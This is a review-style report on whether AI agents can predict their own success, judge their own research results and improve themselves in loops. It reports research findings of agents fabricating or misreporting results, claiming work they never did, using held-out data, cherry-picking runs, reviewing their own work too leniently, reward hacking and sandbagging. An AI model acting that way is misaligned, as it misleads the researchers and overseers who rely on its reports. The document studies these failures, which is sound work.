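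Some models became more selective about which contracts they accepted. By the fifth contract, Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting about half of them, and its profits rose. The other Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 also improved substantially. GPT-4.1 hardly changed and roughly broke even, although it was instructed to treat past failures as a sign of overconfidence. Opus 4 did worse than every Sonnet model, so more capable models did not always learn better from failure.

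The models that improved became only slightly better at telling winnable contracts from the others. They made more money mainly because they declined more contracts. Even after nine contracts, every model's average estimate was still above 50%.

The models' choices were roughly rational given their estimates. Each model accepted contracts when its confidence was above some threshold and declined the rest, and all were somewhat risk-averse. Their poor decisions came mostly from estimates that were too high, so better estimates should lead directly to better decisions, at least when the choice is as explicit as it was here.

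### Estimates during and after the work

In their third experiment, Barkan and colleagues tested whether agents predict their success better once they have seen the code and tried a few things. They used 499 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software faults to repair. Ten models from OpenAI and Anthropic could make up to 70 tool calls per task, and gave a new estimate after each call and a final one after submitting their work.

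All ten models were overconfident, and every Claude Sonnet model became more so as it worked. Only GPT-4o, the weakest of the ten, became much less overconfident. Only four models could distinguish the tasks they succeeded at from those they failed significantly better after finishing than after their first step: GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o1, and GPT-5.1 with reasoning turned off.

The Sonnet models' estimates first became more informative and then less so. Early on, the models' confidence rose quickly on tasks they would go on to complete, which raised their AUROC. Later, their confidence also rose gradually on tasks they would fail, and their AUROC fell below its starting value. The estimates of an agent like this are most useful as warnings early in a task, and a supervisor who waits for the agent to express doubt near the end could easily miss failures.

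Kaddour and colleagues ran a similar test on newer models and harder tasks. They had GPT-5.2 Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 attempt 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, which require changes to about four files on average. A second agent based on the same model estimated the first agent's chance of success at several points. Before the work, it saw only the task and the existing code. During the work, it saw what the first agent had done so far, and afterwards it saw the finished patch (the proposed code changes). In one version of the final review, the researchers told it to look for bugs before estimating.

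| Model | Actual success | Estimate before starting | Three-quarters through | Finished patch | Finished patch, after looking for bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 35% | 70% | 47% | 73% | 61% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% | 67% | 77% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% | 17% | 61% | 47% |

The models' estimates of their chance of success fell as they worked, but the drop did little to distinguish successful attempts from failed ones. The average estimates for the two groups stayed within five points of each other, and Opus 4.5's estimates fell slightly further on successful attempts. Gemini was a partial exception, since its AUROC rose from 0.49 a quarter of the way through to 0.64 later.

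Seeing the finished patch did not help the models predict success either. All three had a lower AUROC in the standard final review than in the estimate before starting, at 0.58 against 0.62 for GPT, 0.51 against 0.53 for Gemini and 0.55 against 0.64 for Claude. None of these differences is statistically significant, as the sample was small and Gemini completed only 22 tasks. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible-looking patch draws attention away from the difficulty of the task. In one case, the early estimate of success was 45% because the agent would need to know the exact name of a browser setting. After seeing a tidy patch, the reviewer raised the estimate to 82%, but the patch failed.

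The models predicted their own success poorly. Even with the best of the three prompts, their Brier scores, where lower is better, were 0.31 for GPT, 0.51 for Gemini and 0.26 for Claude. A constant estimate equal to each model's true success rate would have scored 0.23, 0.17 and 0.20.

The reviewers could read the code but not run it, whereas a working agent can often test its own patch, so the final estimates are probably worse than they would be in practice. This can't fully explain the overconfidence, though, because the agents in the SWE-bench Verified experiment could run code and were also overconfident.

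Asking several models would not have been a good safeguard either. Before the work began, all three models made the same prediction of success or failure on 87% of the tasks, and that shared prediction was right only 13% of the time. Favouritism towards their own work doesn't explain the optimism. In a smaller test, GPT and Gemini both gave GPT's patches higher estimates than Gemini's, and each was overconfident about both sets.

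### What overconfidence costs

Suppose an agent gains 1 for submitting a correct patch and loses 1 for submitting a faulty one. With a probability of success *p*, the expected value of submitting is:

*p* × 1 + (1 − *p*) × (−1) = 2*p* − 1

If an agent gains 1 for each success and loses 1 for each failure, Gemini's average estimate of 77% for finished patches implies an expected gain of 2 × 0.77 − 1 = 0.54 per task. At the actual success rate of 22%, the average result is 2 × 0.22 − 1 = −0.56. Over 100 tasks, that is a loss of 56 instead of the predicted gain of 54.

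Changing the stakes doesn't necessarily solve the problem. At the agent's average estimate of a 77% chance of success, submitting seems worthwhile if the gain from success is more than about 0.3 times the loss from failure. At the actual success rate of 22%, the gain has to be more than about 3.5 times the loss. Between those two ratios, an agent that acts on its average estimate will submit at an expected loss.

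Lowering every estimate by 55 points would make the average correct, but the agent would then withhold nearly all its patches, ending its losses and earning nothing. An agent that could pick out its 22 good patches and submit only those would earn +0.22 per task. Gemini's AUROC of 0.51 means its estimates barely help it find them.

### Whether larger and newer models do better

*Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, 2026) compared two small models with GLM-5.2, one of the strongest models with publicly available parameters, on tasks that an agent completes by typing commands into a terminal. Each model estimated its chance of success from the task description alone. Each predicted rate below is the actual success rate plus the reported overconfidence.

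| Model and benchmark | Actual success | Predicted success | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B, TBLite | 42% | 80% | 38 points |
| Tmax-9B, TBLite | 55% | 77% | 22 points |
| GLM-5.2, TBLite | 73% | 86% | 13 points |
| Qwen3.5-9B, Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 22% | 63% | 41 points |
| Tmax-9B, Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 32% | 56% | 24 points |
| GLM-5.2, Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 62% | 77% | 15 points |

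GLM-5.2, the strongest of the three models, was the least overconfident, mainly because it completed more of the tasks. On TBLite, the models' predicted success rates were within nine points of each other, while their actual success rates differed by as much as 31 points. On one Terminal-Bench task, GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.5-9B both estimated their chance of success at 88%, but GLM-5.2 succeeded in 26 of 32 attempts and Qwen3.5-9B in none.

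All three models lowered their predictions on the harder benchmark by nearly as much as their success rates fell. Within a benchmark, their estimates were less useful. GLM-5.2's Brier score on TBLite was 0.21 (lower is better), much better than the small models' 0.30 to 0.40. But it was no better than predicting a 73% chance of success on every task, which would have scored about 0.20.

If overconfidence shrinks mostly because success rises, it should be worst on tasks that models usually fail, which for current models include open-ended research. The closest test of this is *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (November 2026), which used 100 conjectures in geometric analysis. ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra substantially overestimated its ability to resolve them, but its estimates still helped rank the more promising ones. The paper concludes that a mathematician could use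 the estimates to decide which problems to spend time on, but not to judge which ones the model is likely to solve.

Reasoning has not reliably improved models' predictions of their own success. In the SWE-bench Verified experiment, the four configurations with reasoning turned on were about as overconfident as the others or more so, and were no better at distinguishing tasks they would solve from tasks they would fail. Barkan and colleagues had expected reasoning models to do better because they thought the models' training rewarded noticing a mistake and changing course. However, that training usually rewards a correct final answer, with no extra reward for accurately estimating the chance of success.

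More recent models give mixed results. *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) had agents rebuild programs from scratch and then estimate their own scores on hidden tests. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 overestimated their scores by about 20 points on average, and their estimates had little relation to their actual scores on each program. GPT-5.6 Sol also consistently overestimated its scores, several times giving an estimate in the mid-90s when the actual score was below 50%.

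Unlike the other models, Claude Opus 5 usually underestimated its score, typically by more than ten points. This is weak evidence of progress, because Opus 5 averaged 96.8% on its first attempts and so had almost no room to overestimate. On the one program where it is known to have done very badly, it overestimated about as much as Sol did. Both guessed around 70%, but they scored 7% and 14.5%.

The same study shows how an average can make a model look well calibrated by accident. Before starting, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 both predicted that most programs would take them about an hour and a half. Opus took 85 minutes on average, so its predictions seemed good, but GPT-5.5 took 17.5 minutes, so its predictions were four times too long. Neither model's estimates changed much with the time a particular program actually took.

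The studies only partly cover the models of late 2026. The newest models that Barkan and colleagues tested were Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1, and the newest in the study by Kaddour and colleagues also date from around the end of 2025. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko included GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, but tested only whether they could predict and control their running time. Both models tended to overestimate how long tasks would take. None of these studies compares predicted with actual success for Astra or Claude Opus 5.5, so these two models may not make the large errors that older models made.

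### What better questions can achieve

The simplest way to reduce overconfidence is to change the question. In the study by Kaddour and colleagues, asking the reviewer to look for bugs reduced overconfidence by 13 to 15 points. For one patch that failed, a one-line fix that looked reasonable, a standard reviewer estimated an 85% chance of success. The reviewer asked to look for bugs found that another part of the program would still drop the new information, and estimated a 25% chance.

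For Claude and Gemini, the estimates fell further on faulty patches than on correct ones, which suggests that the search found real faults, although the evidence is too weak to be sure. For GPT, they fell by about the same amount on both, so the reviewer was simply more pessimistic. A statistical correction of GPT's original estimates reduced its calibration error to 0.01, compared with 0.30 for the bug hunt. Calibration error here is the average gap between estimates of a given size and the success rate of the tasks that received them. The bug hunt also cost more, at $0.52 per task instead of $0.23.

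A correction like this requires a record of which past tasks succeeded. Software teams can get one from their tests, but a research agent often won't have one, because a person may need weeks to find out whether a result holds. If the agent succeeds less often at research than at easier, scored tasks, a correction learned on those tasks would probably leave its estimates too high.

In *Beyond Confidence*, Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues (2026) had twelve models answer questions from 38 kinds of task, then rate their confidence and six other things from 1 to 10, including how much effort the task took and how able they were to do it. Effort and ability ratings usually predicted failure better than confidence did. Effort ratings were also less optimistic, and stayed about equally accurate across model sizes. They worked best for tasks that involved a lot of reasoning, while ability and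 confidence ratings worked best for recalling facts.

The best rating for each model beat confidence by about 7 to 10 points of AUROC on average. Part of this gain may be luck, because the best of seven ratings will usually beat any one of them even if all seven are equally good. The finding that effort did well across models is more convincing. Asking models about effort and ability before the task also helped identify which answers to trust. But the models gave most of the ratings after answering, and none of the tests involved long projects.

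### What training can achieve

Developers can also reward a model for accurate estimates. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, did this with reinforcement learning. At every step of a task, the agent stated its chance of eventual success, *c*, and received a reward that included this term:

1 − (*c* − outcome)²

This is one minus the Brier score for a single estimate. If the true chance of success is *p*, the average penalty is *p*(1 − *c*)² + (1 − *p*)*c*². Its slope with respect to *c* is 2(*c* − *p*), so the penalty is smallest when *c* equals *p*. The agent therefore gets the highest average reward by stating the true probability.

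In a simulated household, the training cut the agent's calibration error from 0.42 to below 0.12 without reducing its success rate. The agent improved less at distinguishing attempts that would succeed from those that would fail. AUROC over the first few steps, which measures this ability, rose by 0.05 to 0.10 depending on the reward, compared with 0.02 for an agent trained only to state its estimates in the right format.

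In separate tests on recorded attempts in three environments, training raised AUROC from 0.46–0.58 to 0.68–0.85. But a simple formula that used only the number of steps taken and the length of the output scored 0.79–0.86, and beat the trained estimates in two of the three environments. The longer an attempt has run, the more likely it is to be failing, so an estimate can score well just by falling over time. After Hathidara removed the effects of step count and output length, the trained estimates still scored well above chance, while the untrained ones did not.

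The trained agent mostly learned which tasks it would fail, and it could often predict this from its first step. It was much worse at distinguishing a good attempt from a bad one at the same task. A research agent needs both skills. Hathidara's results also come from small models in simple environments, so they show that the method can work but give little evidence of how well it would work on research.

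In *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026) trained models to make a decision instead of giving a probability. Before answering a mathematics or science question, the model chose whether to solve it or delegate it to a stronger system. To determine which choice was right, they had the model try each question five times. "Solve" was right if the model answered a mathematics question correctly at least once. The science questions required at least three correct answers because they were multiple-choice and the model could guess.

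This kind of training can damage the ability the model is supposed to assess. When Yang and colleagues fine-tuned models on the correct decisions alone, the models kept on average only 34% of their original performance in mathematics and 20% in science, so the decisions they had learned no longer matched their abilities. Reinforcement learning, which rewarded each right decision and penalised each wrong one, left performance intact. In mathematics, it raised the quality of the Qwen3 models' decisions from about 0.5 to between 0.75 and 0.80, on a scale from 0 to 1 that gives both choices equal weight. Gains in science were smaller.

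Discrimination matters here too, because a model can be well calibrated overall and still misjudge which questions it can solve. One of the fine-tuned models chose to solve 82.4% of the mathematics questions and could solve 81.8%, which is almost perfect calibration. But only 79.0% of its individual decisions were right, fewer than the 81.8% it would have got right by attempting every question. The version trained with reinforcement learning made the right decision on 87.8% of questions.

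Larger models did not learn to predict their own success better than smaller ones. After reinforcement learning, the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model scored 0.75 in mathematics and 0.57 in science, compared with 0.80 and 0.67 for the 1.7-billion-parameter model. The test may be harder for larger models because they fail fewer questions and have to identify which ones. Still, nothing in the Qwen3 results suggests that size alone would solve the problem.

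### Acting on a correct assessment

An agent may also recognise that it cannot finish a task and carry on regardless. Chen, Hayashi and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Self-Awareness*, tested this by making ordinary tasks impossible or too ambiguous to complete. In one task, the agent had to recover eleven records when only five had ever existed. The test measures whether an agent can tell what a task allows, which is easier to establish than what the agent itself can do.

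GPT-5.5 identified the obstacle in 54 of 64 such tasks (84%). In 26 of the 64 (41%), it also stopped, gave the right reason and avoided making up a result. Models in the contract experiment mostly acted on their estimates, but the prompt asked them for an estimate and a decision together. An agent in the middle of a long task has to consider without prompting whether it can succeed and whether to continue. Agents in the study by Kirgis and colleagues similarly kept working on papers after their own AI reviewers had found serious faults.

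Chen and colleagues then used an automated search to improve the scaffold, without retraining the model. The share of blocked tasks that the agent handled correctly rose from 45% to 94%, but these were the same tasks that had guided the search. In a second setting, customer service for a shop, they tested the improved scaffold on new tasks. It handled 8 of 32 blocked tasks correctly, the same as before the search, and completed only 9 of 32 feasible tasks, down from 19. A separate search that also rewarded completing feasible tasks produced a scaffold that avoided that loss, but it handled only 10 of the 32 blocked tasks correctly, too small a gain to distinguish from chance.

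## Whether agents can judge their own research results

After an experiment finishes, an agent has to decide whether to believe the result. This requires finding the actual mistake, if there is one, not just predicting the chance of failure.

In the fine-tuning example, several faults could explain why the model trained on ordered examples scored three points higher. A bug might have given it more training steps than the shuffled model, or test problems might have leaked into its training data. The baseline might be weak because the agent tuned the learning rate for the ordered model but not for the shuffled one. None of these faults would stop the program from running, and each would make the result look better.

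The lead could also be due to chance, especially if the agent tried many versions. If ten ways of ordering the examples have no effect but each has a 5% chance of looking significant, there is a 40% chance that at least one will. *Inference after coding agents* (2026), which offers a statistical correction for this problem, found that agents' tendency to select favourable analyses depends on the model and the context.

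The same mistake can affect both an agent's work and its check of that work. *Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which Claude Fable 5 planned to test four variants of a method at two settings, but its launch script included them at only one. The agent then wrote a program to check that every run had finished, but took the list of runs from the script instead of the plan. The program reported 41 out of 41 runs complete, although four planned experiments had never started.

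### How an automated reviewer compares with people

The AI Scientist, the system behind the workshop paper, includes an Automated Reviewer. A language model writes five reviews based on the NeurIPS guidelines, then acts as the committee chair and decides whether to accept the paper. Yamada and colleagues compared its decisions on ICLR papers with the conference's own. The decisions from 2017 to 2024 might have been in the model's training data, but those from 2025 were not. They took their human baseline from the 2021 round of NeurIPS's two-committee experiment.

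| Reviewer | Decisions matched | Rejected papers it would accept | Accepted papers it would reject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human reviewers, NeurIPS 2021 | 73% | 17% | 52% |
| Automated Reviewer, 2017–2024 papers | 65% | 45% | 17% |
| Automated Reviewer, 2025 papers | 63% | 52% | 17% |
| Rejecting every 2025 paper | 56% | 0% | 100% |

Yamada and colleagues call this performance comparable to that of human reviewers, partly because of balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on accepted and rejected papers. It is 66% for both the human reviewers and the Automated Reviewer on 2025 papers. But the human reviewers rejected about half of the good papers, while the Automated Reviewer accepted about half of the bad ones, which is the more serious error for an agent that checks its own work.

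If only ten of an agent's 100 papers deserved acceptance, the Automated Reviewer, at its 2025 error rates, would accept about eight of those ten and 47 of the other 90. Only 15% of the papers it accepted would be good. At human reviewers' error rates, the figure would be 24%. Both figures are low because most of the papers are bad.

A reviewing program's agreement with conference decisions also doesn't show that a paper's claims are true. Conference reviewers mostly judge what a paper says and seldom rerun its experiments, so a program can match their decisions without being able to detect a reported result that the code never produced. Yamada and colleagues used the Automated Reviewer to show that The AI Scientist's papers improve with newer models and more computing time, but some of that improvement could be in how convincing the papers are.

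An automated reviewer can also be too harsh to be useful. *The AI Scientist* (2024) reports that the original version of its reviewer matched 70% of decisions on 500 ICLR papers, while rejecting every paper would have matched 59%. In an independent test, *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist* (2025) found that the reviewer recommended rejecting all seven papers the system wrote. Those rejections may have been correct, but they didn't help the system choose between the papers.

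More recent AI reviewers do better on some measures. The reviewer in *AppliedScientist* (2026), a system that revises papers in response to fresh AI reviews, matched conference decisions 76.2% of the time. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), models judged individual points from reviews of papers in Nature-family journals, which is a narrower task than finding the faults themselves. The models agreed with expert scientists about as often as the experts agreed with one another.

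Gaddipati, Muhammed and colleagues (2026) tested automated review of AI-written papers in *MLReplicate*. They turned eight outstanding papers from ICML 2025 into research specifications and gave them to six research systems. Automated reviewers accepted 10 of the 37 papers that were long enough to review. People with machine learning research experience then reviewed those ten, three to a paper, and in 59% of their reviews they reported that the paper had fabricated or unsupported claims. The human reviewers' average overall ratings were between borderline reject and reject.

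The automated and human overall ratings were only weakly correlated (0.29), though the correlations were higher for soundness (0.77) and contribution (0.84). These figures are very imprecise because they come from ten papers, all of which had already passed automated review. The systems also ran on older models such as GPT-4o and o3-mini.

Human reviewers can miss invented results too. One of the systems, CycleResearcher, doesn't run experiments, so any new experimental results in its papers could not have come from its own work. Yet the reviewers reported fabricated or unsupported claims in only 33% of their reviews of its papers, the lowest rate of any system they reviewed.

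### How often papers by agents make unsupported claims

Auditors can find more by comparing a paper with its code and records. Lee and colleagues asked scientists, most of them from US national laboratories, for 15 unpublished follow-ups to their own papers, in fields from plasma physics to machine learning. Nine agents wrote a paper on each. The scientists also set the conditions a paper had to meet, and the agents knew all of them in advance.

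None of the 135 papers met every condition, and 114 failed the integrity check. In 90 papers, the text didn't match the code. Reported numbers contradicted the evidence in 85, and 68 papers claimed work the agent had not completed. Newer models did much better. GPT-6 Astra passed the integrity check on 11 of its 15 papers, GPT-5.6 Sol on six and Claude Opus 5.5 on four. The other six agents failed it on every paper.

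A paper fails the integrity check if it breaks even one rule. *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani et al., 2026) re-examined the verdicts and found that the papers had failed 20% of the individual criteria. Some errors were fairly small, such as claiming ten repeated runs when there had been nine, or 400 passes through the training data when there had been 320.

Alfaqeeh and colleagues labelled 211 reported results by hand and found 53 without proper support. Of these, 47 appeared in the agent's files but belonged to a different experiment, measure or run, and the other six did not appear at all. For example, one paper gave a baseline's score as the new method's, and another gave a standard deviation as an average error. Better record-keeping could prevent many of these mix-ups, but both kinds of error would mislead a reader who relies on the paper.

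Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Text*, found a lower rate of problems in machine-learning projects by the AutoSOTA system. Of its 188 projects, 96 had enough code and data to audit, and 28 of those had at least one mismatch between the claims and the code. The rate might differ for the projects they couldn't audit.

Other studies have found higher rates. Alfaqeeh and colleagues report that MLR-Bench, a 2025 test of open-ended machine-learning research, found fabricated or invalid results in about 80% of inspected cases. These rates aren't directly comparable, because the studies use different agents and count different faults.

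False claims often appear where readers are less likely to look. *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* (2025) found that the writing agent described several supporting experiments that never happened, despite instructions not to do so. The main results were usually sound. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) describes an incident in which Fable 5 gave accurate tables of results alongside three false statements about a paper's structure, with no obvious difference in tone.

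Some faults amount to reward hacking. Shen and colleagues found leaked test data or labels in seven of the 96 projects. Lee and colleagues found that agents had used held-out data during development in 23 of 135 papers. Agents faked results outright in only two of the 135, by typing them into the code. METR found more deliberate cheating in its tasks, but those tasks have an automatic score to exploit.

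Agents can also mislead by choosing which results to report. In Epoch AI's InnovationEval, as Alfaqeeh and colleagues summarise it, agents repeated nearly identical training runs and submitted the best result on each dataset. They mentioned this only in passing or not at all, although their records show that they knew about it. Little of the claimed improvement remained without the runs that the rules barred them from selecting.

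### Self-review, a fresh copy and another model

Agents are usually too lenient when they review their own work. Lee and colleagues restarted each agent up to five times so that it could reassess its submission, and stopped when the agent judged the work complete. Only one of the 135 submissions was complete. They read 64 runs closely and found overly lenient self-checks in 58 of them.

In 34 of those runs, the agent noticed that it had missed a requirement but wrote up the shortfall or settled for a weaker solution. Sol, for example, started writing the paper after recognising that its method missed the data-efficiency target and did worse on all three materials in a transfer test. The agents in the study by Kirgis and colleagues behaved similarly.

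A fresh copy of the model has no bias from having made the earlier decisions, but it has the same gaps in knowledge. Few studies directly compare self-review with review by a fresh copy, and the closest comparisons are discouraging. In *rTaste* (2026), agents proposed experiments and ranked them. Auditors valued the agent's first choice most in 38% of cases, compared with 20% for a random pick. A separate judge based on the same model did about as well. In a study by Kaddour and colleagues, fresh copies reviewed finished patches and were close to chance at telling good patches from bad.

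Models may also favour their own work. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (2025) summarises earlier research in which models such as GPT-4 could recognise their own text, and models that were better at this preferred their own text more strongly. The bias grew when a model repeatedly refined its own answers. A research agent that keeps revising a paper using its own judgement could have the same problem.

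This bias is hard to measure because a model's own answers may really be better. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) warns that simple comparisons don't separate bias from quality, and describes studies that do so with tasks that have verifiable answers. It also reviews evidence that models favour others from the same family, which would make a model from the same family a less independent reviewer. The rankings in rTaste also agreed more with judges from the same company than with judges from other companies.

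GPT-6 Astra judged the papers in Lee and colleagues' study, but it was also one of the agents and got the best results. Alfaqeeh and colleagues therefore had Claude Opus 5.5 judge 30 of the same papers. It passed 12, while Astra had passed six. Opus 5.5 also found the papers by OpenAI's agents the cleanest, so favouritism is unlikely to explain all of Astra's lead. Opus 5.5 was more lenient than Astra towards every company's agents. On the individual criteria, the difference was largest for agents from Anthropic, its own developer, at 8.6 percentage points, compared with 2.2 for OpenAI's, but this could be due to chance.

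Each judge was very consistent when it regraded a paper, but the two judges disagreed on eight of the 30 papers. Asking one model several times therefore reduces random error but can hide a mistake it makes every time.

Alfaqeeh and colleagues also compared three ways of checking individual numbers. The first only searches for the number in the agent's files. The second has Opus 5.5 judge whether the closest matches in the files support the claim. The third is an ordinary program that compares the words around the number in the paper with the labels in the files, and tests whether slightly altered numbers would match equally well.

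| Check | Unsupported numbers accepted | Supported numbers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| The number appears somewhere in the files | 50 of 53 (94%) | 100% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 19 of 53 (36%) | 95% |
| Program that matches labels and context | 7 of 53 (13%) | 49% |

Neither Opus 5.5 nor the program is good enough alone, because Opus 5.5 accepts over a third of the unsupported numbers and the program fails to confirm half of the supported ones. They work better together. On claims not used to tune the methods, 51 of the 52 numbers that both accepted had proper support. An agent could publish the numbers that both accept and send the rest to a person.

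The reviewing procedure can matter as much as the model. Shen and colleagues used GPT-5.4 in two scaffolds to look for mismatches between claims and code. In Codex, a general coding scaffold, it found 19 of the 28 faulty projects, but the reported accuracy figures imply that it also wrongly flagged 47 of the 68 sound ones. In ReAgent, which extracts each claim and looks for the corresponding code, it found 23 and wrongly flagged 16. This suggests that a structured review can reveal more than asking a model to check a project, though people would still need time to resolve the 16 false alarms.

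A different model isn't always a better reviewer either. Alfaqeeh and colleagues cite research showing that a second model can catch errors the first misses, but that the reviewer's ability matters as much as its independence. If the original model is strong, a copy of it might catch more errors than a weak model from another company.

### Where outside checks can replace self-judgement

Self-judgement matters less if something outside the model can reject bad results. Ding and colleagues argue that results are trustworthy when a verifier, rather than the model, determines what counts. A proof assistant such as Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules. Systems such as FunSearch and AlphaEvolve run each program that a language model writes and keep those that score well. A model can therefore make progress even if it judges its own ideas poorly, because the bad ones mostly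 just waste time.

The test has to be very reliable if the agent makes many attempts. Suppose one attempt in 1,000 is correct and the test wrongly passes 1% of the faulty ones. For every correct attempt, about ten faulty ones will then pass. A sound proof assistant lets none through, but most tests in AI research are much less strict.

Some parts of AI research have good checks, but few have one that settles everything a researcher wants to know:

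| Research task | Outside check | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Prove a theorem about a learning method | Proof assistant | Whether the theorem's assumptions fit real systems |
| Make training code faster | Timing, and tests that the output is still correct | Whether the gain carries over to other hardware |
| Fine-tune a better assistant | Hidden benchmarks and human votes | Skills that neither measures |
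| Show that a new method beats an old one | Held-out data, repeated runs and independent replication | Whether the old method had a fair chance |
| Explain why a method works | Further experiments, which someone has to design | Whether another explanation fits equally well |
| Choose a question worth studying | None that gives a quick answer | Whether the answer will matter |

Even a successful rerun can miss serious faults. If test data has leaked into training, rerunning the code will reproduce the inflated score. Shen and colleagues reproduced the reported numbers in 33 projects, but eight of these still had mismatches between the claims and the code. Inspecting the code caught seven of the eight.

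Agents are also unreliable at replication, so their failures are weak evidence against a result. In *RECLAIM* (2026), the strongest agent tested, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, reproduced 41% of papers that came with code, data and trained models, 27% when it had to train the model first, and 12% when there was no code. A failed replication by such an agent would be especially weak evidence against new work that exists only as a written description.

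Held-out data becomes less useful each time an agent uses it to choose between methods. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) tuned coding agents on data from one year, tested their work on data from a later year, and found that each gain had been partly overstated. It also found that a few attempts are enough to pick a good piece of work, but ranking two versions of an agent takes tens of runs. Agents can also make evaluations misleading by deliberately underperforming, which OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) discusses.

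Outsiders often lack the records they need to check a result. Of the 24 research systems that Ding and colleagues examined, 83% had released code, but only 38% had released the random seeds or execution records needed to reproduce a run. Only 38% reported any method for checking that an idea was new. The novelty figure is less certain because the people who classified the systems agreed about it less often than about released material.

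Nine of the 24 systems worked in a closed loop. In seven, the loop only reran steps mechanically. In another, the developers claimed to have a working check, but no one outside had confirmed it. Only the ninth had an externally validated check. It tested its ideas against physical measurements, and it predates language-model agents.

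## Systems that try to improve themselves in a loop

A system that tests changes to itself against a reliable outside check can keep the ones that work and look for more. Developers have published many such systems, but they usually measure how good the final version is, not whether each version is better than the last at finding improvements, which recursive improvement also requires.

### The improver test

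Researchers can test whether a system has become a better improver by giving the original and the improved version the same new target and budget. If the improved version produces a larger gain, it is the better improver. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) call this a swap test in *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*.

The gains in an ordinary run don't show whether later improvers are better than earlier ones, because the system being improved changes too. Chen and colleagues give the example of two systems, A and B, that both score zero. Any improver would raise A's score by 0.1 and B's by 0.8. If an early improver works on A and a later one works on B, the later one looks eight times as good, although the two are equally good. Near the top of a scale, a better improver may also add fewer points than a worse one did at the bottom.

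In symbols, let *g*(*s*, *I*) be the average gain when improver *I* works on system *s* with a fixed budget. The test asks whether, for the same *s*:

*g*(*s*, *I*_new) > *g*(*s*, *I*_old)

An ordinary run only gives *g*(*s*₁, *I*₁), *g*(*s*₂, *I*₂) and so on, with a different system each time. Many teams instead compare a loop that can change its improver with one that can't. This shows whether allowing such changes improves the results over a whole run. But the two loops are soon working on different systems, so the comparison doesn't show that a later improver is better than an earlier one.

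### Four public systems

*Darwin Gödel Machine* describes coding agents that rewrite their own code. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve searches for better algorithms. Amazon's A-Evolve-Training fine-tunes a language model, and Weco AI's AIDE² rewrites a research agent.

| System | What it can change | What stays fixed | What scores the changes | Does the improved version make the next change? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
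| Darwin Gödel Machine | The agents' own code | The archive of agents and the method of choosing which to modify | Two coding benchmarks | Yes |
| AlphaEvolve | Algorithms and other programs | The evaluator | Automatic tests | No |
| A-Evolve-Training | Training code, training data and its plan for the next round | The starting setup and the rules of the loop | An internal test and a public leaderboard | No, but the revised plan guides the next round |
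| AIDE² | A research agent's code | The language models, the agent that does the rewriting and the rule for accepting changes | Hidden data from three kinds of task | Not in the main run |

A Gödel machine is a theoretical program that changes itself only when it can prove the change is an improvement. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025) replaces the proof with a test. In each iteration, the system picks agents from its archive and has them modify their own code to produce new agents. According to *Beyond Superintelligence*, this raised performance on the software-repair benchmark SWE-bench from 20% to 50%.

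Since the agents do the rewriting, an agent that codes better might also be better at improving itself, but a benchmark score is only indirect evidence of that ability. Chen and colleagues cite research on similar agents in which an agent's own score could diverge from its descendants' scores.

AlphaEvolve also tests its changes, but it works on programs other than itself. Its results include a faster way to multiply matrices, and *Beyond Superintelligence* reports that some of its algorithms now go into Gemini, Google's family of language models.

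When Gemini proposes an algorithm that speeds up the training of the next Gemini, one generation of AI helps train the next. By Amdahl's law, the benefit is small if the algorithm affects only a small part of the training. Faster training alone doesn't make the next Gemini better at proposing algorithms, although Google could use the time it saves to train a stronger model.

In *A-Evolve-Training*, Shi, He and colleagues (2026) ran their system for four rounds over several weeks on a 30-billion-parameter NVIDIA model. In each round, one of eight identical agents repeated the baseline to measure noise, while the other seven tried different changes to the training. Every round restarted from the same setup, which people had built and checked, and only the plan for what to try next carried over.

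The model's score in a public contest on logic puzzles rose from 0.80 to 0.86. The best human entry scored 0.87, and the system placed eighth out of roughly 4,000. This is strong evidence of autonomous engineering, like the results of agents that train a separate model in RSI Arena. But the fine-tuned model never ran the loop, so its higher score can't show that the loop became better at improving models. Shi and colleagues also ran the system on models with 120 billion and 550 billion parameters, but had no human results for comparison.

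### AIDE² and its improver test

*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes AIDE², a system that comes closer to recursive improvement because it tries to improve a research agent. In the inner loop, an agent that uses Gemini 3 Flash writes code for research tasks, such as training a model to reach a target. In the outer loop, an agent that uses Claude Opus 4.7 reads the results and rewrites the inner agent's code. The system keeps the new version only if it scores higher on data that the inner agent never sees. Every version has the same budget for each task.

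In eight days without human help, the outer agent proposed 99 rewrites and the system accepted seven. The inner agent's grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778. A research agent that Weco's engineers had developed over two years scored 0.749.

The starting agent always built on its best solution so far. The final version switches between five strategies, and every five steps it tries a different strategy on the best solution. It also gives the language model a short summary instead of the full history. This made typical prompts 7 to 50 times shorter on the outside benchmarks, which left more of the budget for new attempts.

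The final version matched or beat the engineers' agent on four outside benchmarks, including one on weather forecasting, which was unlike any of the tasks used to choose the rewrites. On a separate set of 38 cases, the final version reward-hacked 32% of the time, compared with 55% for the starting agent and 39% for the engineers' agent. The difference from the engineers' agent is only about three cases.

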